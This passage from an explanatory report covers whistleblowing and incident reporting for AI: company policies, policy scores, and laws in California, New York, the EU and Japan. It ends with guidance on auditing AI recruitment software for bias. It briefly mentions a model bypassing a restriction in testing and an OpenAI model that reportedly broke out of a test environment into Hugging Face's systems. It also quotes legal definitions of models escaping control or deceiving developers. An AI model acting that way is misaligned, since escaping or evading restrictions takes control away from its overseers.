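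*CALLBACK*, the newsletter of NASA's reporting system, puts the total at more than 2.3 million reports, with over 10,000 now arriving in a typical month. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert are still useful, because a confusing runway sign may cause trouble only once a year at each airline but still show up clearly in the combined records.

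Two promises persuade people to report. The first is confidentiality. The FAA promises not to seek the reports from NASA, and its policy prohibits using them for enforcement. The second is limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the person had no violation in the previous five years and sent NASA a report within ten days (NASA, 2021). Neither promise covers reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA forwards to the relevant agencies with the names attached.

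An external reporting route for AI could collect near misses, such as cases where a model bypassed a restriction in testing but did no damage. It would be especially useful for ordinary services, where hundreds of small providers rent the same few models and none of them sees enough failures to recognise a common cause.

The protections would transfer less well. Promising leniency works for pilots because they typically report mistakes in the cockpit and fear the regulator. An AI engineer typically reports a decision by management and fears being dismissed by the employer, which a regulator's leniency does not prevent. Engineers also hold no licence that a regulator could agree not to suspend. Removing names would protect them less too, because a pilot is one among many thousands, while a report about an unreleased model might point to a team of ten.

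A collector also needs secure funding. Wiles reports in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that some pilots feared cuts to ASRS in 2025, when NASA asked for public comments on it. The pilots' association AOPA heard that this was only a routine review.

### Inside first, or straight outside

Companies prefer to require staff to report internally first, which is quicker and keeps sensitive findings secret but puts the risk on the employee. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. In 2021, 75% of the whistleblowers in the SEC's successful cases had reported internally first, but people who had done so made up 95% of the retaliation cases it documented. If both figures described the same group, reporting internally first would make retaliation about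 six times as likely, but they describe different groups, so the true ratio is unknown. Part of the difference is unsurprising, because an employer cannot punish someone for an outside report it never hears about.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department, because company lawyers must act in the company's interest. That advice may suit someone with evidence of fraud by the chief executive, but it would be excessive for a recruiter who has noticed that the screening software misreads one type of CV.

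A sensible compromise lets staff choose freely between the internal channel and a regulator. Going to the press is harder to undo, so the policy can limit protection for it to cases where the other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. The Future of Life Institute uses roughly that test when it rates companies' policies.

### Anonymity, and reports that are false

The recipient of a confidential report knows the reporter's name and promises to keep it secret, while nobody knows who made an anonymous report. Anonymity protects better against leaks, but an investigator who cannot ask questions may have to drop a vague complaint. A two-way mailbox largely solves this problem by letting the investigator and reporter exchange messages without revealing the reporter's identity. An employee who reports anonymously and is later dismissed will also struggle to prove that the dismissal was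 punishment if the manager did not know about the report.

False reports take up investigators' time, and an accusation can hurt a colleague's career even after the investigator rejects it. In a race between developers, a false alarm the day before a launch could also be expensive. OpenAI's policy withdraws protection from anyone who knowingly makes a false or misleading report, but protects those who had a reasonable belief that turned out to be wrong. This is a good rule because penalizing every mistaken report would mostly silence honest people who are unsure, and doubt is normal when the question is whether a new model is dangerous. Investigators can protect the accused by looking for a second source before naming them to anyone.

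### A deadline for the reply

Without a deadline, a company can delay resolving a complaint indefinitely. The Future of Life Institute looks for an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

Investigators reasonably object that a tight deadline encourages them to close difficult cases early, but three months is too long for a screening model that retrains daily. Two deadlines therefore work better than one. Somebody should decide within days whether the service can safely continue or a planned release can go ahead, while the full investigation can have a later deadline. If the company misses either deadline, the insider should gain the right to take the case to the next recipient, so that the company no longer benefits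 from delay.

### Confidentiality terms and security secrets

A carve-out is a clause stating that employees may make certain reports despite their duty of confidentiality. Without one, employees may be afraid to report even where the law would protect them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* describes a 2024 complaint to the SEC in which whistleblowers said OpenAI's agreements kept staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

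AI companies worry that a broad exception for whistleblowers would let staff hand over trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have cited this concern in lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections, according to The Information. A report could also harm the public more than the fault it describes if it contains the steps for breaking a model's safeguards or the access details for its stored weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

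The designer of a reporting route can set what an insider may share according to who receives it. A regulator with secure systems can see everything. An adviser needs only the insider's question, and the press needs only a description of the danger that leaves out technical instructions. A company that rejects even the regulator's access has to explain why it can trust thousands of employees with its secrets but not a public official.

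Carve-outs also have to cover staff whose job involves talking to outsiders. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord under which companies would work with an external auditor or evaluator. Two days later, the company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article Koch wrote with two co-authors, gives both accounts. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. Koch leads AIWI and is openly critical of OpenAI, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. A written list of what staff may tell each evaluator would have made it much easier to determine.

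### Paying for information

Even a well-protected insider may lose their career for reporting, so some governments pay for reports. The usual model is the SEC's programme, which pays people 10–30% of the money collected when their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million.

Some evidence suggests that financial rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. The US False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at large US companies. In health care, where the government is a major customer and these rewards are often available, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may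 not explain the whole gap.

The main objection to rewards is that they tempt staff to let a problem grow and then report it to the regulator for the money. The SEC's 75% figure suggests that most successful claimants still raise the problem inside the company first. Very large awards could still backfire, as they do in Zheng and Nan's model.

A reward makes up for the risk of reporting only if the sanction is large enough. For example, suppose an engineer has $2 million of equity, close to what Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he left OpenAI, and faces a 60% chance of retaliation that would wipe it out. The expected loss is 0.6 × $2 million, or $1.2 million. If one report in four succeeds and the award is 20% of the sanction, the expected reward is 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%, of the sanction. The sanction must therefore reach $24 million for the expected reward to equal the expected loss.

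The required sanction depends heavily on the assumptions. With an award of 10%, it would have to be $48 million, and with 30% it would be $16 million. If only one report in ten succeeded, it would rise to $60 million. Better protection that cut the chance of retaliation from 60% to 20% would lower it to $8 million. The calculation omits lost salary, legal fees and the years a case can take, which would all raise the figure, as well as moral motives, which would lower it. Most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied acted partly for moral reasons, and such people may need only enough money to make the risk bearable.

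Rewards of this type fit AI services poorly. If a danger breaks no law, there is no sanction and therefore no reward. For a labeller with $10,000 at stake, a sanction of only $120,000 would be enough on the same odds, but a case that small falls below the SEC's threshold. A fund that replaced what insiders lost through retaliation would avoid both problems, because its payments would not depend on a sanction. On the assumptions above, it would cost an average of $1.2 million for each engineer who reported. AIWI already offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers.

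### What AI companies promise

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its reporting policy. Critics noted that the policy routed reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* added that most OpenAI staff had no secure contract and could lose large future payouts if the company fired them.

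The January 2026 version of OpenAI's reporting policy grew from three pages to thirteen and gave the compliance team the central role. Staff can report through an anonymous line or go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. AIWI, which had discussed the earlier policy with the company's leaders, found that the new one wholly or partly met eight of its thirteen recommendations. AIWI still found no appeal process, no clear independence for the compliance team and no published measure of whether the system works.

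The new policy also treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. A report of fraud can lead to an investigation with interviews and documents, but a report that a model lacks safeguards leads to a review of whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance may pass the matter to senior leaders or to a committee of the board. An engineer who disagrees with the decision may therefore learn only that it was made.

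Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. Other misconduct was left to policies that were not public. Staff can report anonymously through software from the hotline firm NAVEX. Reports go to the executive in charge of the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. AIWI praised Anthropic for being the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system.

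The Future of Life Institute scores these policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mainly from international standards and EU law. The table combines its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* from July and November 2025 with the 2026 index.

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
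| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | not rated | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For comparison, the institute scored ISO 37002, the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems, at 8.35 in July 2025. The institute awards no points where it has no information, so part of the rise in company scores since then may come from companies disclosing more. Google and Meta had published no full policy by mid-2026 and earned much of their score by answering a questionnaire.

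Small differences among the top scores mean little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes a line that lets the company communicate with reporters while they stay anonymous. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6, level with Google's. The shared weaknesses are more informative. No company earned a point for measuring how well its reporting system works, having an outsider certify it, or watching for retaliation in the year after a case closes.

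Scores for written policies are also weak evidence of conduct. Meta has a middling score, but it obtained a ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff form their own view of why it happened.

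### Signs of a dead channel

The clearest warning sign is a channel that receives no reports, but how much this means depends on the company's size. Suppose a healthy channel gets one report a year for every 100 workers. A vendor with 20 workers would then go a full year without reports about four times in five, just by chance. A developer with 500 workers would have such a year less than once in a hundred years, so a year without any reports there should worry the board.

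A channel can also be busy and still fail to pick up safety concerns. If a developer's hotline receives fifty complaints about expenses and bullying and none about models, staff probably do not trust it with safety concerns or do not know that it accepts them. Other bad signs are cases that close on time without anything changing, people who leave within a year of reporting, and contractors who never call. A sudden rise in the share of anonymous reports may mean that people have become afraid.

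Press leaks suggest that staff have found the official route useless. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Some of them may have raised their fears internally and lost the argument, so the story alone does not prove that either company's official route had failed. Both boards still have reason to compare the fears in the press with the reports in their own files.

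A board or an auditor can also check directly whether the reporting route works. The Future of Life Institute's benchmark is that at least 70% of staff agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so outsiders can notice when the numbers drop sharply. The easiest check is to send a test report. An auditor could ask a worker at the labelling contractor to send one to the screening vendor, then count the days until somebody replies.

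## What whistleblower laws cover and whom they leave out

A company can promise not to punish insiders who report problems, but if it breaks that promise, they need a law that protects them. Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect, which subjects they cover, who may receive the report and what a court can do about retaliation. Insiders usually can't get help from a court unless the law covers them, the subject of their report and the person or body they reported to.

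Most whistleblower laws protect employees who report lawbreaking. They would therefore protect an engineer at the recruitment vendor who finds that its screening software rejects older applicants much better than they would protect the following two people. A labeller at the contractor that supplies the vendor's training data sees colleagues fill in labels at random. A safety researcher at a frontier developer in San Francisco believes that a new model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, but the company's planned release breaks no law.

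### California's law for frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). The act applies to developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a general-purpose model, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach.

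An employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A model's wrong dosage advice would probably not meet this definition even if it killed 60 hospital patients, and neither would a chatbot's contribution to many separate deaths.

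An employee may also report a breach of the act itself, however small the danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an engineer at one of these companies who discovers that a test promised in the framework never took place can report it. These developers can weaken their frameworks, but they must publish each material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

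The report may go to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The act does not protect people who go to the press or an independent adviser. It also does not list outside evaluators as recipients, although contact with outsiders was part of the dispute when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

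SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Suppose a researcher makes a report to the Attorney General, and three weeks later the developer dismisses the researcher and says it was cutting jobs. The researcher has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. A list of planned job cuts dated before the report would help the developer, but a manager's later recollection might not be enough.

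This rule could help in cases like OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026, where outsiders could not tell whether her objections to a product launch were the reason. But the rule applies only to protected reports. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had raised concerns about child safety, which SB 53's definition of catastrophe would probably exclude.

A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The court must consider whether the developer's conduct would frighten other employees into silence when deciding whether to issue the order. An employee who wins may also recover legal fees. The act's best-known penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies to failures such as not publishing required documents or not reporting incidents, but not to retaliation.

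Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports and gives the reporter an update every month. Directors and officers receive the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in a report. Employees must receive notice of their rights. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary each year. The first summary should give outsiders some idea of whether anyone is reporting to the Attorney General.

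### The dispute over who is covered in California

SB 53 gives these protections only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A member of a safety team clearly qualifies. An engineer who trains the model, or a salesperson who learns what a customer wants to do with it, probably does not, even if they have better evidence than the safety team. The definition does not mention former employees, so it is unclear how much it would help people like the staff who left OpenAI under its exit agreements.

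An earlier version of the bill's whistleblower section covered contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for state legislators in the bill's last days, lists their removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The committee noted that this would leave auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without protection under that section. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

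Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the act for its internal channel and for notifying staff of their rights, but still thought its protections inadequate.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected even to the narrowed section because it would create a special whistleblower law for one industry. They argued that existing law already protected staff who reported illegal conduct, and that tying protection to illegality set a clear standard. They considered "specific and substantial danger" subjective, especially in research, where experts may disagree about what counts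 as a risk.

Their claim about existing law is only partly right. They cited a section of the state's labour code on unsafe working conditions, which does little for a researcher worried about danger to the public. They also cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which mainly protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against investors. Their argument about subjectivity is stronger, because a company needs to know which complaints have legal consequences. But that argument supports defining danger precisely, not giving a contractor less protection than an employee with the same evidence.

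"Illusion" is too strong a word for the result, however, because section 1102.5 of California's labour code protects employees in general when they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a breach of the law. SB 53 expressly leaves that section in place, so an engineer outside the safety team is still protected when reporting that a large developer has ignored its own framework. But the engineer lacks SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and has no guaranteed access to the anonymous internal channel. Contractors are worse off, because section 1102.5 also covers only employees.

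The narrowing may have helped SB 53 pass. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding predecessor that also contained whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) follow the model of California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Both acts take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 California's is the only one of the three in force.

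Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential reporting channels and protection for employees who raise AI safety concerns. Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), lists stronger internal reporting duties among the features that distinguish the Illinois act from the other two.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts whistleblower protections among the obligations that New York and the other two states impose. According to the California committee, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered contractors as well as employees and set a penalty of $10,000 per violation. Whatever the RAISE Act adds, insiders in New York also have a general law that is unusually useful to them.

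Section 740 of New York's labour law protects people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct either breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It applies to employers in any industry and sets no minimum number of deaths. It also covers former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors. They may report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, unless, for example, the danger is imminent and serious. A court can order the employer to reinstate the person, make up lost pay and, in serious cases, pay punitive damages.

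Sayidali and colleagues write that state whistleblower laws mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, and they describe New York as the exception. Illinois is at least a partial exception too, because its general whistleblower law has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety since January 2025. Thousands of ordinary employers already operate under these general laws, which weakens the Californian business groups' objection that a very similar standard was too subjective.

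### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, trainees, shareholders and former staff, as well as people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It covers job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation.

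The Directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. The EU's AI Act extended the Directive to breaches of the act itself from 2 August 2026. The Directive does not cover dangers that break no rule, but it covers conduct that appears to obey a rule while defeating its purpose. A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and stays protected if it turns out to be wrong.

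A whistleblower may report either through the company's internal channel, which every firm with at least 50 workers must have, or to a public authority. The Directive protects going to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action or the public faces imminent danger.

The European Commission's AI Office is the authority for general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online tool that accepts reports in any official EU language and lets anonymous insiders exchange messages with the office. The AI Office supervises the models themselves, so a complaint about recruitment software built on one would normally go to a national authority.

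Under the EU Directive, a whistleblower who goes to court has to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. In California, the employee must also show a link between the report and the harm, but the employer then has to meet a higher standard of proof than in the EU. Whistleblowers in the EU can also obtain interim protection and full compensation. Each member state implements the Directive through its own law, so penalties and procedures vary.

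### Japan

Japan's amended Whistleblower Protection Act took effect on 1 December 2026. The act already covered employees, company officers, agency workers and people who work on a contract for another business. The amendment adds freelancers, including those whose contract ended within the past year. It also voids agreements that forbid whistleblowing and bars employers from trying, without good reason, to identify a whistleblower.

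If an employer dismisses or disciplines an employee within a year of a protected report, the court now presumes that the report was the reason. A manager who dismisses someone for reporting can face up to six months in prison or a fine of ¥300,000, and the company a fine of up to ¥30 million. In California, an employer that breaches section 1102.5 also commits a crime, and an individual can face up to a year in jail.

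The act, however, covers only breaches of several hundred listed statutes, and only where the breach carries a criminal or administrative penalty. Japan's main AI law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, imposes no penalties, so a report that someone ignored it is not protected. An insider would have to find a breach of some other law, such as the one on personal information. A report of falsified training records, the kind of hidden problem that led Arisa Ema to call for a whistleblower system in 2021, would be protected only if the falsification broke one of the listed laws.

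The table compares the laws in force in December 2026.

| Law | Who has protection | Subject of the report | Recipient | Proof and remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who handle the risk of serious incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, responsible colleague | Employee shows the report contributed, then employer must rebut it clearly; court orders, legal fees |
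| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Breach of law | Public body, manager | Same two steps; damages, civil and criminal penalties |
| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Breach of law, or substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor, public body | Ordinary civil standard; reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages |
| EU Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' workers, former staff, applicants | Breach of listed EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channel, public authority; press in limited cases | Employer must disprove retaliation; interim protection, compensation |
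| Japan's act | Employees, officers, recent leavers, contract workers, freelancers | Breach of a listed law that carries a penalty | Employer, public authority; press in limited cases | For employees, presumption of retaliation for a year; criminal penalties |

### How the three people fare

SB 53 was written for people like the safety researcher. Its list of catastrophic risks includes biological weapons, the researcher's job is to assess such risks, and the researcher can report to the Attorney General even though the release is legal. The difficulty is that the law requires a "specific" danger. A test in which the model helped novices through a difficult step in making a pathogen would probably be enough. A belief that one week of testing was too short might not be, because it concerns what nobody has checked. In that case, the researcher could look for a promise about testing in the company's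 framework and report the company if it broke that promise.

A colleague in the same office who trains models could report the broken promise under section 1102.5 but could not rely on SB 53 to report the danger. In New York, both could report the danger. In the EU, the researcher would need to report a legal infringement. A seriously dangerous release would often infringe the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In Japan, the researcher would probably have no protection.

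The labeller has the least protection in the United States. SB 53 does not apply to the vendor or the labelling contractor, and it would not protect the labeller even if the customer were OpenAI. Random labels may breach the contractor's agreement with the vendor, but breaching a contract is not usually illegal, and bad data in recruitment software poses little danger to public health. New York's law covers independent contractors, but the labeller would still need to report a kind of problem that the law covers.

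The EU Directive covers a supplier's workers, and the AI Act sets standards for the data used to train recruitment software, which it classes as high-risk. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone those standards to as late as December 2027, and vendors cannot breach them before they apply. A labeller in Kenya or India would also find it hard to use a European court against a local employer. Until the law improves, the best protection for such workers may be a contract in which the employer buying the software requires the vendor to accept reports from its suppliers' workers and to stop using any supplier that punishes them for reporting.

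SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer at the vendor either, because the vendor adapts a rented model and has not itself used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer. Ordinary law offers more protection. Age discrimination in hiring is illegal under both federal and Californian law, so section 1102.5 protects an engineer who has reasonable cause to believe that the software discriminates unlawfully and tells a manager or a public agency. New York's law does the same. If the engineer thinks only that the bias test was careless, or that the software rejects good candidates at random, there may be no law that applies.

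In Europe the engineer has a different difficulty, because the Directive does not list discrimination law among the fields it covers, though some countries' own laws go further. The engineer may therefore need to report the problem as a breach of data protection law or, once the AI Act's rules for recruitment software apply, of that Act. They need advice before reporting, because the law can protect them if they describe the same evidence as one kind of breach but not if they describe it as another.

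### Federal proposals in the United States

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of substantial and specific dangers, but it applies only to government employees. The laws for private companies cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen the danger and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them.

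Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill this gap. It would protect staff who report, inside or outside the company, what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. Employers could not use contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration, out of public view. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending the protection to contractors.

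Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom leads AIWI, consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal, though they think it still leaves important gaps. They note that federal law has used the bill's standard of danger for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. This is a good answer to the objection that the standard is too vague to apply. But the standard will still be hard to apply to new models, because courts and agencies may have little evidence about what those models can do.

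The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026, and Congress was still working on the defence bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a separate bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It includes whistleblower protections but could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

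Obernolte and Trahan argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government) that AI's risks do not stop at state lines. Their argument reasonably extends to whistleblowers, since a researcher's protection now depends on whether they work in San Francisco or New York. But a national law would help insiders only if it protected them at least as well as the state laws it replaced. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the draft bill met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

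On 23 July the sponsors introduced part of the framework as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte lists audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks among the bill's requirements and promises a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. The announcement does not mention whistleblowers.

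A uniform federal standard could weaken California's protections even if it left the whistleblower section unchanged. That section is in the state's labour code, separate from the rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. If a federal law displaced only those rules, employees could still report a catastrophic danger under the whistleblower section. But they could no longer report a breach of the displaced rules as a breach of Californian law, and protection for such reports is the only way SB 53 helps staff outside the safety team. A federal bill could avoid this by expressly preserving state whistleblower protections and protecting reports of breaches of the new federal rules.

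Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was pressing for a committee vote in September (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The White House has also tried to restrain the states, through a December 2025 executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds from those whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but the order did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

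Another objection is that whistleblower protection may become an easy substitute for regulating AI. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* supports protecting insiders but warns that relying on them alone would put enormous pressure on individuals. Most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 cases suffered retaliation, and a more favorable burden of proof helps them only after they have been retaliated against. Regulation would also widen the protection, because most of these laws cover only reports of broken rules.

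## Commissioning an audit of an AI service or its provider

Whistleblowers can report only what they see. If nobody at the recruitment vendor has compared how its software treats different groups of applicants, nobody there can report that it treats one group badly. An external auditor can make that comparison if somebody commissions it.

In its 2023 study of AI audits, the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives divides the decisions involved in commissioning an audit into six questions: why the service needs an audit, which claims the auditor should test, what is in scope, when the work should happen, who should do it, and which other parties it involves. If the client and the auditor leave any of these open, they may not discover until the end that they expected different audits.

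### The reason for the audit and the claims to test

An employer choosing screening software wants to know whether it finds good candidates without breaking discrimination law. The vendor wants a report to show to customers, and may accept one that covers only data security. An applicant would want to know how often the software rejects people who could do the job. Whoever commissions the audit has to choose among these aims, and the choice affects how much the audit should cost. The study describes a risk-based approach, in which riskier services get more thorough and more expensive audits.

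Some organisations commission an audit because the law requires one. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit. The EU's AI Act requires providers of recruitment software to complete a conformity assessment before they sell it. Article 43 of the act lets them do this assessment themselves, although *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes hiring systems among those that independent "notified bodies" evaluate. An employer therefore cannot assume that software with the EU's conformity mark has passed an outside audit.

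The Institute for Future Initiatives calls the claims that an auditor tests "proof propositions", and gives fairness, transparency, safety, security and privacy as examples. Existing methods, such as SOC 2 reports, partly cover security and privacy. In a SOC 2 report, an auditor gives an opinion on a service company's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Fairness is harder to audit because it has several definitions, and a client who asks only whether the software is "fair" leaves the auditor to pick one.

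Two common definitions of fairness compare groups. Statistical parity means the software advances the same share of each group. Equalised odds means it advances the same share of each group's suitable applicants and the same share of each group's unsuitable ones. Suppose half of one group and 40% of another are suitable. Software that made no mistakes would satisfy equalised odds but fail statistical parity, because it would advance 50% of one group and 40% of the other. When groups differ in this way, software can meet both definitions only if its recommendations are no better than chance.

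Auditors can seldom apply equalised odds to hiring, though it may seem the fairer test, because employers like Company A rarely learn which rejected applicants were suitable. Auditors can still measure statistical parity, which ignores suitability, using only a record of who applied and who advanced.

### Auditing the system or the organisation

An audit of the system examines the service itself. For recruitment software, the study's list of what to examine includes the trained model and its design documents, the training data, the servers, the cameras that record interviews, and whether the employer tells applicants that AI is involved.

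In an audit of the organisation's controls, the auditor reads records and interviews staff to find out whether the company has sensible rules for managing the service and follows them. In the recruitment case, the auditor might check whether several people review the labels on past applications, whether managers have trained the staff who use the software, and whether developers release only versions that score above a set threshold.

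A company can pass one of these audits and fail the other. Suppose the vendor has the same release rule as Company A, under which at least 70% of the applicants that the model passes must receive a job offer. The auditor picks 50 releases and finds that each met the target and had the right approvals, so the controls worked as designed. But the target doesn't measure how many good applicants the model rejects, so the software could turn away nearly every older applicant and still meet it. Software that did so would fail a fairness audit of the system. An auditor of the controls might also criticise the rule, but only if the client had included fairness among the claims to test.

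Conversely, a system can pass an audit even though its provider has poor controls. For example, an auditor might find that the current version advances every group at nearly the same rate, but that the developers have never run a fairness test themselves and any of them can replace the model without approval. The system passes by luck, and a later version may fail the same test.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers tools for doing both kinds of audit together. They include a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each of those people, and a rubric that rates both their process and the quality of the outcome. A client who can afford only one kind of audit will get more from testing the system if the model stays fixed for a year, and more from auditing the controls if it changes every week.

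### A worked test for bias

Suppose an auditor collects the screening software's recommendations for 700 applicants and compares men with women.

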